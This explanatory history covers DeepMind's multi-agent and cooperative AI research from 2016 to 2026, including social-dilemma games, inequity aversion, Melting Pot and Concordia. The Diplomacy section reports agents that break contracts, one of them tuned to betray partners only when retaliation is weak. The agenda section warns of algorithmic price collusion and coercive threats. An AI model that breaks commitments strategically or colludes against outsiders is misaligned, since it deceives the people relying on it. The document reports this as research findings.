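# Google DeepMind's research on multi-agent systems and cooperative AI: a history from 2016 to 2026

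## The first experiments: learning agents in social dilemmas, 2016–2017

Since about 2016, a changing group of researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, has studied when artificial agents with partly conflicting interests cooperate. An agent here is software that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. The first papers used small neural networks playing simple video games, while recent ones mostly use large language models. This report uses "the program" as a label for these papers, whose author lists overlap, and not as the name of a department.

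Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel were co-authors of both main early papers. Leibo had studied computational neuroscience at MIT. He started at DeepMind as an intern in 2010 and joined full time after his doctorate in 2013, according to *Multiagent Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's notice of his talk on "a research program concerned with reverse engineering human cooperation". Graepel came from Microsoft Research, where he had helped build the system that ranks Xbox players. He joined DeepMind in 2015, contributed to its Go program AlphaGo and led research on multi-agent learning, according to LSE's *From AlphaGo to AGI* (2026).

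In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind's main method at the time was reinforcement learning, which Silver's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) described as trial and error driven only by rewards or punishments. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, which Graepel considered multi-agent learning. The notice of his February 2017 Turing Lecture, IanVisits' *The Role of Multi-agent Learning in Artificial Intelligence Research at DeepMind* (2017), presents AlphaGo alongside the new work on cooperation.

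In Go, however, one player's win is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Most dealings between people are mixed-motive, meaning that their interests partly align and partly conflict.

Several learners in one world are also harder to study than one. A single learner normally faces fixed rules, so an action that worked in some situation will, on average, work there again. This may no longer hold when a second learner is present, because each one changes its behavior in response to the other. Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors notices that the other favors rock and learns to play paper. The other then learns to play scissors, and the first player now loses by playing paper. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes another difficulty that matters more for cooperation: agents that each maximize their own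 reward may produce a poor result for the group.

### A dilemma in a single move

Game theory had a standard model of that second problem. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, took over four conditions that make such a game a social dilemma, and gave the Prisoner's Dilemma these payoffs, with the row player's first:

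| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

So R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, and all four conditions hold:

| Condition | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | 3 > 1 |
| R > S | Mutual cooperation beats being exploited | 3 > 0 |
| 2R > T + S | Mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other | 6 > 4 |
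| T > R (greed) or P > S (fear) | There is some reason to defect | 4 > 3 and 1 > 0 |

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) interprets the third condition as a comparison with alternation. Players who took turns would average 2 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who each reason correctly about their own interest therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The fourth condition is met if either of its two halves holds. In Chicken (R = 3, P = 0, S = 1, T = 4), only greed tempts a player to defect, because a player facing a defector does better to cooperate. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0, T = 3), nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, but a player who expects the other to defect does better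 to defect too.

### From single moves to whole policies

Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas contain no button marked "defect". Cooperating takes time and skill, and it comes in degrees. Each side sees something of what the other is starting to do, though neither sees everything. They therefore moved the dilemma into a Markov game, a game of many steps in which the players' joint actions determine the next state of the world and each player's reward. A pair of policies then has a long-run value for player *i*, which is the expected sum of that player's rewards with later ones discounted:

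$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots\right]$$

The numbers 0, 1, 2 count the steps from the starting state. Player *i*'s reward at each step, r, depends on the state and both players' actions, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at the paper's usual setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one of cooperators and one of defectors, whose long-run values satisfy the four inequalities from at least one state. R is now what each player earns when both follow cooperating policies for the whole game, T is what a defecting policy earns against a cooperating one, and so on. To find these numbers Leibo and colleagues went through four steps:

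1. They trained agents under different conditions, some of which made conflict worthwhile and some of which did not.
2. They sorted the resulting policies into cooperators and defectors.
3. They drew policies from the two sets and matched them in every combination.
4. They averaged the rewards over many episodes, filled in the four cells of a payoff matrix and checked the inequalities.

Step 2 involves judging which policies count as cooperators and which as defectors. The formal definition uses a measure of behavior, such as how often a policy attacks, with one cut-off for cooperators and another for defectors. Policies in between belong to neither set. In the experiments, though, the researchers sorted policies by their training conditions, counting those from peaceful conditions as cooperators. The matrix therefore describes a choice between two fairly extreme ways of playing and omits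 those in between.

Researchers still use this definition. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), by Guo, Fang and colleagues including Leibo, uses a version for any number of players, and *Fairness over Equality* extends the definition to players with unequal payoffs.

### Gathering

In the first of the two games, Gathering, two agents move around a small grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. An apple grows back a set number of frames after an agent takes it. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits "tag" the rival, which then leaves the game for a set period. Tagging earns no reward. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game.

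Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much long-run reward will follow each available action. DeepMind was already known for applying the method to Atari video games, where, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, it passed 75% of a professional player's level in more than half the games. The networks for Gathering had only two hidden layers of 32 units. The share of actions an agent took at random fell from 100% to 10% over training, and the rest of the time it took the action with the highest estimate. The two agents were independent learners, meaning that each treated the other as part of the environment and had no model of the other's learning.

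After 40 million training steps, agents trained in worlds with scarce apples or long absences fired often, while those trained with plentiful apples or short absences fired less. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later in training, it nearly always rose.

In the payoff matrices, most of the settings that counted as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, where both greed and fear give agents a reason to defect. Greed is a reason because an agent that removes its rival has all the apples to itself. Fear is a reason because a peaceful agent facing a defector never gets time alone with them, while two defectors take turns tagging each other, so each gets some. P, the payoff for mutual defection, is therefore larger than S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

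### Wolfpack and the effect of network size

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The rule reflects the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. Defecting means hunting alone. A larger bonus for joint captures and a wider radius both led to more cooperation, and Leibo and colleagues observed two forms of it. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff matrices were those of Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

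Both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a theorist who looked only at the payoff matrix would expect the same behavior in each. The researchers next changed the agents instead of the environment, and two of the changes had the same effect in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, in Gathering probably because tagging a rival brings a benefit only later, once the rival has gone. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less.

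Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attributed this to how hard each behavior is to learn. In Gathering, picking apples hardly depends on the rival, but hitting a moving rival with a beam is hard, so a larger network makes defection easier to learn. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and hunting together takes coordination, so the extra capacity helps agents learn to cooperate. The explanation fits the pattern well, although the researchers compared only two network sizes and did not separately measure how hard each policy was to learn.

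The network-size result is the main argument for the new kind of model. The paper acknowledges that a more realistic model would not be worth its extra complexity if it led to the same conclusions as a two-by-two matrix. A matrix cannot produce the network-size result because it does not represent how hard it is to learn to cooperate or defect.

### The "highly aggressive" agents

The press mostly wrote about the beam. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* presented the experiment as an insight into the psychology of selfish machines, and ScienceAlert described what happens when DeepMind "feels like it's about to lose". The paper's term for the rate of beam use, "aggressiveness", contributed to this coverage. But the agents had no built-in preference for attack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's plain-language account (Leibo, Lanctot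 and colleagues, 2017), states that tagging does not trigger a reward. The beam was useful only because it gave an agent time alone with scarce apples, and where apples grew back fast enough, an agent had nothing to gain from using it. The Wolfpack results also showed that greater capacity did not make agents hostile in general.

Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, went to the other extreme, writing that we learned "nothing at all" from the experiment and that people who do not want agents to shoot should not give them guns. The designers had indeed supplied the weapon, but the agents had the same beam in every version of Gathering, and how much they used it depended on the supply of apples and on how much they gained by removing a rival. Leibo stressed this finding about incentives to reporters. He said in Bloomberg News' *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*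 (2017) that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment.

### Twelve agents and a commons

Later in 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, introduced a game with more agents and a resource they could destroy. Apples grow back only near other apples. The chance that an empty spot regrows in a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If an agent strips a patch bare, no apples regrow there for the rest of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by picking fast, but the group does better when its members show restraint, a situation known as the tragedy of the commons. As before, the agents were independent deep Q-networks with a beam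 that earned no reward, but the beam now removed its target for 25 steps.

Individual scores say little about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the group as a whole:

- **Efficiency** is the total reward of all agents per step.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so that 1 means equal shares.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If they strip the map early, it is low.
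- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at each step, that is, not in time-out.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases. In the first, which the researchers called naïvety, the agents wandered about and picked the apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. They found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it. This phase lasted roughly 900 episodes. In the second phase, tragedy, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they destroyed the stock in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

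From about episode 1,500, in the maturity phase, agents learned that when apples were scarce they could tag a rival and take its share. They then began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose, ending slightly above their starting level. Because several agents were in time-out at any moment, fewer were picking, and the apples had time to grow back. In a run without the tagging beam, Perolat and colleagues found that agents often used up the apples before the episode ended and that sustainability finished considerably lower, which supports this explanation.

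This was not a cooperative solution. The researchers compared policies that tag with policies that do not, much as in the two-player matrices, and found that late in training a player did better by tagging, whatever the others did. The stable outcome was therefore for everyone to tag, although the group would have earned the most if seven players had not tagged.

Perolat and colleagues also studied exclusion by giving the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a territory, drove the others off and kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. The researchers then gave every agent the beam again and built maps with walled regions. When regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one collected far more apples than the rest. This advantage faded with further training if the regions were equally good,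 but lasted if one was richer. Early learners had no advantage when regions had more entrances or the map had no walls.

### Describing selfish learners

Leibo and colleagues took what they called the descriptive view, asking "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" rather than what each agent should do. Each learner creates a shifting environment for the other, and they made no effort to remove this effect because they considered it part of what the model should capture. Neither paper tried to build cooperative agents. The following year, researchers changed the agents' own motives by making them dislike unequal outcomes.

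DeepMind's hopes for the method went well beyond the evidence. Leibo and colleagues suggested that trained agents could stand in for the rational actor of economics, and that researchers might use them to test policies for the economy, traffic or the environment. The experiments were simulations on small grids, with no human players. Leibo told Bloomberg News that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer what another agent intended. The 2017 dilemma paper limits its interpretation to cooperation that arises "by habit", without deliberation. Human communities usually settle commons problems by bargaining, persuading or appealing to an official, none of which the agents could do. Perolat and colleagues took the agents' partial success as a sign that trial and error may sometimes be enough, but in the main experiment that success came from agents removing one another.

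More capable agents can still deplete a commons. In 2026 Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in a considerably harder version of the 2017 apple commons, using teams of five copies of the same model. The agents could not communicate, and they had to discover hidden rules about which apples gave the most reward and regrew fastest. Every team depleted the apples, including the team made up of the strongest model, which reasoned explicitly about the dilemma in its notes.

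## From selfish learners to a cooperative AI agenda, 2018–2022

In the 2017 experiments, each agent learned only from the apples it collected itself. People often cooperate better in similar situations. One explanation from behavioral economics was that many people dislike unequal outcomes, sometimes even when they benefit from them. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built this dislike into learning agents to see whether groups of them would cooperate.

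Hughes and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of giving every agent the group's total reward because it assumes the altruism they wanted to explain. That approach also works worse as groups grow, since each agent is rewarded for apples that others picked and learns little about the effect of its own actions.

### A penalty for earning less and a penalty for earning more

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed a formula for this dislike in 1999. If player *i* earns a payoff of r, that player's utility is:

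$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i \cdot \text{Behind}_i - \beta_i \cdot \text{Ahead}_i$$

"Behind" is the sum of how much more each richer player earned, divided by the number of other players. "Ahead" is the same calculation for how much less each poorer player earned. Hughes and colleagues compared the α term, a penalty for earning less than others, to envy, and the β term, a penalty for earning more, to guilt.

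Suppose three players earn 2, 6 and 10, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The middle player is 4 behind the richest, which lowers their utility by 0.5 × 4 / 2 = 1, and 4 ahead of the poorest, which lowers it by another 0.25 × 4 / 2 = 0.5. The middle player's utility is 6 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5. The richest player's utility is 8.5, more than the 6 each player would get from equal shares, so a mild guilt penalty alone does not remove the temptation to get ahead.

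The formula assumes that everyone receives a single payoff at the same time. In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different moments, so an agent that ate an apple one step before its neighbor would briefly count as rich and then as poor. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The discount factor is γ, and λ is another setting that controls how fast the total fades. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would add 1 to an agent's total when eaten and still count for about 0.35 ten steps later. At every step, an agent learned from its actual reward minus the penalties calculated from these totals. It could also see every other player's total.

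### Cleanup and Harvest

The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games where each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth slows as waste builds up in a distant river and stops once the waste passes a certain level. Each episode starts above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Agents cannot pick apples while they are at the river, so each does best if the others do the cleaning.

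Harvest closely resembles the 2017 apple commons, where apples grow back only near other apples, but the chance of regrowth is at most 5% per step instead of 10%. Agents cooperate by doing some work in Cleanup and by limiting how many apples they pick in Harvest. In both games, agents can fine each other with a beam that deducts 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. The two penalties helped in different places:

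| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt (earning more)** | Large improvement when all five agents had it, with two of them cleaning regularly | Small improvement when all five had it |
| **Envy (earning less)** | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one of the five had it |

In Cleanup, an agent that has eaten more than the others can shrink its guilt penalty fastest by cleaning, which produces apples for them to eat. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine those who are ahead, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive to them. In Harvest, fines work well because they immediately penalize picking too much. Guilt works poorly there because who is ahead depends on the arrangement of apples, which changes quickly.

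The benefit also disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. Selfish learners struggle in these games partly because the damage from overpicking or neglecting the river appears long after the actions that caused it. With an immediate penalty, the agent doesn't have to discover that connection.

The envious agents in Harvest kept the apples growing, but the group lost a large share of its rewards to fines. The guilty agents in Cleanup avoided this loss.

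### What the designer had to supply

The researchers gave the agents a dislike of inequality and chose its strength, so the experiment shows the effects of such a motive but not its origin. A later study by Wang and colleagues (2019) let simulated evolution set the agents' motives. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), altruistic motives did not evolve in that study when an agent's evolutionary success depended only on its own rewards, but they could evolve when the success of group members was linked.

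The method also requires agents to see each other's rewards. One of the 2018 paper's arguments against rewarding agents for the group's total was that this figure may be private in realistic settings. Inequity aversion has the same problem, because it needs a running total of each player's rewards.

The guilty agents were also easy to exploit, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledged. A selfish agent in Cleanup can stay in the apple field while guilty ones clean, which is why guilt worked only when most of the group had it. One envious agent was enough in Harvest, but it had to give up some of its own reward to fine others, and envy did not help in Cleanup. A designer would therefore need to know what kind of dilemma the agents will face before choosing their motives, and would need to control most of the agents.

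### "Open Problems in Cooperative AI"

Designers will often lack that control, because many AI agents will act for different people and companies. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) took the agents' basic preferences as given and asked how AI could help the parties reach outcomes better for all of them. They finished a first draft in August 2019 and the published version in December 2020, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

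Allan Dafoe, the first author, was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The other seven authors were at DeepMind: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. Larson also held a post at the University of Waterloo.

They defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, humans and machines, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They argued that the field had neglected this problem in favor of games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In a rough keyword analysis, studies of such games received about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work, compared with 2% of economics papers' citations.

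Dafoe and colleagues organized the research around four capabilities, and used simple games to show why each may be needed:

- **Understanding.** Two researchers would both gain by working on the same topic. One cares which topic it is and the other does not. If the flexible one does not know the colleague's preference, they may choose different topics and both lose.
- **Communication.** In Stag Hunt, fear can prevent cooperation even between players who know each other's payoffs perfectly. If one announces "stag" and the other believes it, both have a reason to follow through.
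- **Commitment.** In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking does not remove the temptation to defect. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate.
- **Institutions.** Players often cannot make such commitments alone. Contracts, reputation systems, social norms and laws can make promises credible or change what people gain by breaking them.

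The agenda differs from AI alignment, which tries to make an AI system's goals match what its user or developer intends. Dafoe and colleagues called alignment a "vertical" problem because the human's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" problems, which involve several parties whose wishes all count. Solving one kind of problem does not solve the other. For example, two assistants that serve their own users perfectly could still end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other.

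### When cooperation does harm

Cooperation can harm outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues warned that companies' pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and that better tools for cooperation can also help criminals. Cooperative skills can also be used to coerce others. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Separating cooperative skills from coercive ones may be hard, because successful cooperation often relies on punishment, as when a court enforces a contract.

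Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless proposed that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill would tend to do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They also pointed to the long-run growth of larger cooperative groups in biology and human history. Much of this argument depends on the gains being widely shared, because if one company or government gets much better at making threats, nothing cancels its advantage. Dafoe and colleagues presented the claim as a hypothesis and left open when it holds.

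### Keeping promises in Diplomacy

DeepMind researchers used Diplomacy, a seven-player board game set on a map of Europe, to study commitment. Players negotiate and then all move at once. They need one another's support to make progress, but the rules don't make them keep their promises. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, including Bachrach, Graepel and McKee, took DeepMind agents that already played the game without communicating and gave them a simple way to agree on contracts for the next turn.

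In one version, two agents could only agree not to attack each other. In the other, a contract specified every move both would make. The agents simulated what might happen under possible contracts and looked for deals that balanced how much each side would gain over having no deal.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. With peace contracts alone, they won up to 56% more often. The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts. Some of these "deviators" assumed their partner would keep the contract and chose the best move in response, winning two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

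Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them, which reduced the deviators' advantage. Others retaliated for the rest of the game, choosing moves that raised their own chance of winning and lowered the deviator's. When these retaliating agents were in the majority, they won more often than deviators did.

The researchers also tuned a more selective deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It broke a contract only when the immediate gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts, depending on the type of contract, and won at most 1.7% more often than its opponents. With peace contracts, it first broke one on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns.

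The agent kept its promises because it rarely gained by breaking them, and it stopped when that changed. As with inequity aversion, the researchers had built in the motive that sustained cooperation, in this case the inclination to retaliate. Retaliation also disadvantages the agent that carries it out. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of sanctioning agents was only close to stable, since its members could have an incentive to stop punishing or to start breaking contracts themselves.

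### Cleanup with human players

None of these experiments showed whether people behave like the agents. Kevin McKee, who co-authored both the 2018 paper and the agenda, led several studies with human participants. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a distinct color and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked identical to each player, and the display showed only the player's own cleaning.

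Groups cleaned more and earned more when players could identify one another. They mostly shared the work by taking turns at the river rather than dividing the river into territories, and the more consistently a group took turns, the more it earned.

The researchers also trained agents to care about their reputation. The formula had the same form as the one for inequity aversion, but it compared how much agents had cleaned instead of earned. It penalized agents heavily for cleaning less than the group's average and lightly for cleaning more. These agents, too, cleaned more and took turns more when they could identify one another.

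The match in the amount of cleaning is weak evidence for the model, because in the anonymous condition the researchers had scrambled the information the agents' motive depended on. The turn-taking is stronger evidence, since nobody had programmed it. In their later account of the experiment, Hughes and colleagues pointed out that the 2018 model would not predict any effect of anonymity, because its guilt and envy terms depend on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. Inequity aversion can therefore make agents cooperate in Cleanup without explaining why people do. Hughes and colleagues noted that motives other than reputation might also fit the results.

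In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied which agents people would choose to play with. They recruited 501 people to play Coins, a game in which taking a coin of the other player's color earns one point but makes that player lose two. They made some agents selfish and others considerate, and randomized half the moves of some agents of each kind to make them clumsy. In the final experiment, 301 people each played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. How warm the agent had seemed predicted this choice better than the person's score did, while how competent it had seemed made no significant difference.

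McKee's group later used AI to change the conditions under which people cooperate, which was closer to what the agenda called institutions. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), groups of 16 people played a cooperation game for real money over 15 rounds. A trained "social planner" suggested which players should form or break connections, and the players could refuse. By the last round, people cooperated 77.7% of the time with the planner, compared with 42.8% when connections stayed fixed and 61.2% under a rule that kept cooperators together and cut them off from defectors. The planner had learned a gentler approach than this rule, usually placing defectors among a few cooperators instead of isolating them.

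### The *Nature* comment and a new foundation

The agenda soon attracted money from outside DeepMind. On May 4, 2021, *Nature* published "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", a comment in which Dafoe and several co-authors announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. GovAI, Dafoe's research center, says in its summary *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the 2020 paper led to the foundation's creation.

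The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit focused on the quality of life of future generations, committed $15 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's early website. The center has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation's early list of prospective trustees included Dafoe, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei. Graepel later became a trustee, and Leibo and Hughes became advisers.

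The Cooperative AI Foundation planned to fund research, scholarships and workshops, and to host tournaments for cooperative AI systems. It also adopted the 2020 paper's concern about misuse, and says it wants skills that improve welfare in many settings to advance faster than skills that are just as useful for deception or threats. Applying that policy requires a way to measure how well an agent cooperates, including with partners it has never met.

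## Melting Pot and Concordia: testing cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together adapt to one another, so a high score may only show that they can handle the partners they trained with. Their cooperation could break down when a newcomer behaves differently. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting and normally check for it by testing a system on data it did not see in training, such as new photographs for an image classifier. In 2021, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in the same environment, had no widely accepted test of this kind.

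Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, proposed a collection of games with ready-made partners. They illustrated the need for it with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in both cases, among people and rival companies' cars they have never encountered.

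Making a new test for reinforcement learning takes a lot of work, because it is like designing a new computer game. But when several agents share a game, each is part of the others' environment, so Leibo and colleagues could make a new test by putting new partners into an old game and could train those partners with reinforcement learning.

### How a Melting Pot test works

A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game's map, objects and rules, and the background population is a set of agents that the testers supply. Developers may train their own agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but these agents never meet the background population before the test and cannot learn during it. The score is the average reward of the agents being tested, called the focal agents.

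In "resident" scenarios, focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and may have to adopt the other agents' conventions. The 2021 version also included tests in which copies of a single agent filled every place, which revealed when groups had relied on a fixed division of labor.

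The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

One of the new version's scenarios uses Cleanup, a game where apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Seven agents first train together for a billion steps each. The testers then place six of them, the focal agents, with a bot that cleans only when at least two other players are cleaning. If all six stay among the apples, the bot doesn't clean either, and the apples stop growing. If two of them go to the river, the bot joins in. Apples grow fastest when two players clean at once, so the focal agents do best if one of them keeps cleaning beside the bot.

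Other Cleanup scenarios call for different behavior:

| Background population | Focal agents | What works best for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Four altruists that clean a lot and never retaliate | 3 | Eating apples and leaving the cleaning to the altruists |
| Three free riders that never clean | 4 | Cleaning all at once, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them |
| Four turn-takers that switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps | 3 | Cleaning while the turn-takers eat |

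An agent that always cleans wastes its time among the altruists, and a group that never cleans gets nothing when the free riders join it. To do well across the set, agents have to respond to what their partners do.

### How prosocial agents fared

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. They trained a selfish version of each, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. Agents often scored well in training and badly in the tests. In a substrate based on Stag Hunt, for example, prosocial versions of two algorithms matched the selfish ones in training but scored closer to random play in the tests. The prosocial agents had trained only with partners that cooperated, so they had learned only cooperative strategies, and defectors could exploit them.

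Prosocial agents also did worse than selfish ones overall. They were exploitable, and their shared reward made it hard to learn the effect of their own actions, a known problem with such rewards. The exception was Cleanup, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than an agent acting at random. Hughes and colleagues had noted in 2018 that their guilty agents were easy to exploit, and Melting Pot let researchers measure that weakness across many games.

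Leibo and colleagues found that background populations usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents. The main score doesn't count this benefit, which matters if the background population stands for the public.

Prosocial agents again did worse overall in Melting Pot 2.0, but they did best in several social dilemmas, including Cleanup, an open apple commons and, unlike in 2021, Stag Hunt. Among the algorithms, a simple general-purpose method moved from last place to first, ahead of one designed for multi-agent games. Agapiou and colleagues thought this was mainly because of an added technique that keeps rewards on a common scale. They had not tuned the algorithms carefully and warned against using the results to judge any of them.

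Individual scores can also mislead. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. In the game Coins, trained agents seemed to do well only because the random agent did so badly. Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

### One turn of play in Concordia

Language was the largest area of research missing from the first Melting Pot. Its agents could not promise, bargain or explain themselves, although people settle many conflicts that way. In December 2023, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced Concordia, a software library for simulations in which agents act by describing in English what they want to do. Their paper, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, had ten authors, five of whom had also worked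 on Melting Pot.

A Concordia agent is a language-model agent, meaning that a large language model produces its actions and surrounding code supplies its memory and instructions. Another language model with its own code, the game master, runs the world. The name comes from games like Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player narrates what happens to the others. Suppose that Alice, an agent in a simulated town, needs bread:

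1. Alice observes that the bakery is about to close. Concordia stores this as a sentence in her long-term memory.
2. Her components update. Each is a piece of code that tracks one aspect of her life, such as her identity, her plans or her money. It can search her memory and have the language model summarize the results, or use ordinary calculation.
3. Concordia combines the components' texts into a prompt that ends by asking what Alice will do next. The language model writes an attempted action, such as "Alice buys a loaf of bread."
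4. The game master decides what happens. If the loaf costs three coins and Alice has two, it tells her that she cannot buy it. If she has enough, it records the sale and deducts the price.
5. The game master tells any agents who would have noticed. If Bob was next in line, he now remembers that Alice took the last loaf.

Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote the two central steps as:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(z_t)) \qquad\qquad e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(z^{\text{GM}}_t),\, a_t)$$

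Here *p* is the language model, and ~ means that the text on the left is sampled from its predictions. Neither formula contains a reward. Alice's action, *a*, continues a prompt that the function *f* builds from the current states of her components, *z*. The event, *e*, continues a prompt built from the game master's components and Alice's attempted action.

### Appropriate behavior instead of reward

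Vezhnevets and colleagues argued that Concordia agents differ from both reinforcement learners and the rational actors of economics. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy to collect more of a reward that someone else defined, while a Concordia agent's behavior changes because the text describing the agent and its situation changes. A rational actor compares the likely results of several actions and chooses the best, whereas the language model in a Concordia agent only predicts how the text will continue.

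Vezhnevets and colleagues replaced the reward with three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is the agent in, what kind of person is it, and what does such a person do in such a situation? An agent can still appear to pursue goals, for example if the prompt tells it to act like an economist, and a designer could add a component that learns by reinforcement. The researchers also cautioned that powerful agents of this kind would not necessarily be safer than goal-driven ones.

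Their argument covers only how Concordia uses a language model. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning after training them to predict text, so rewards may still have influenced which actions an agent chooses.

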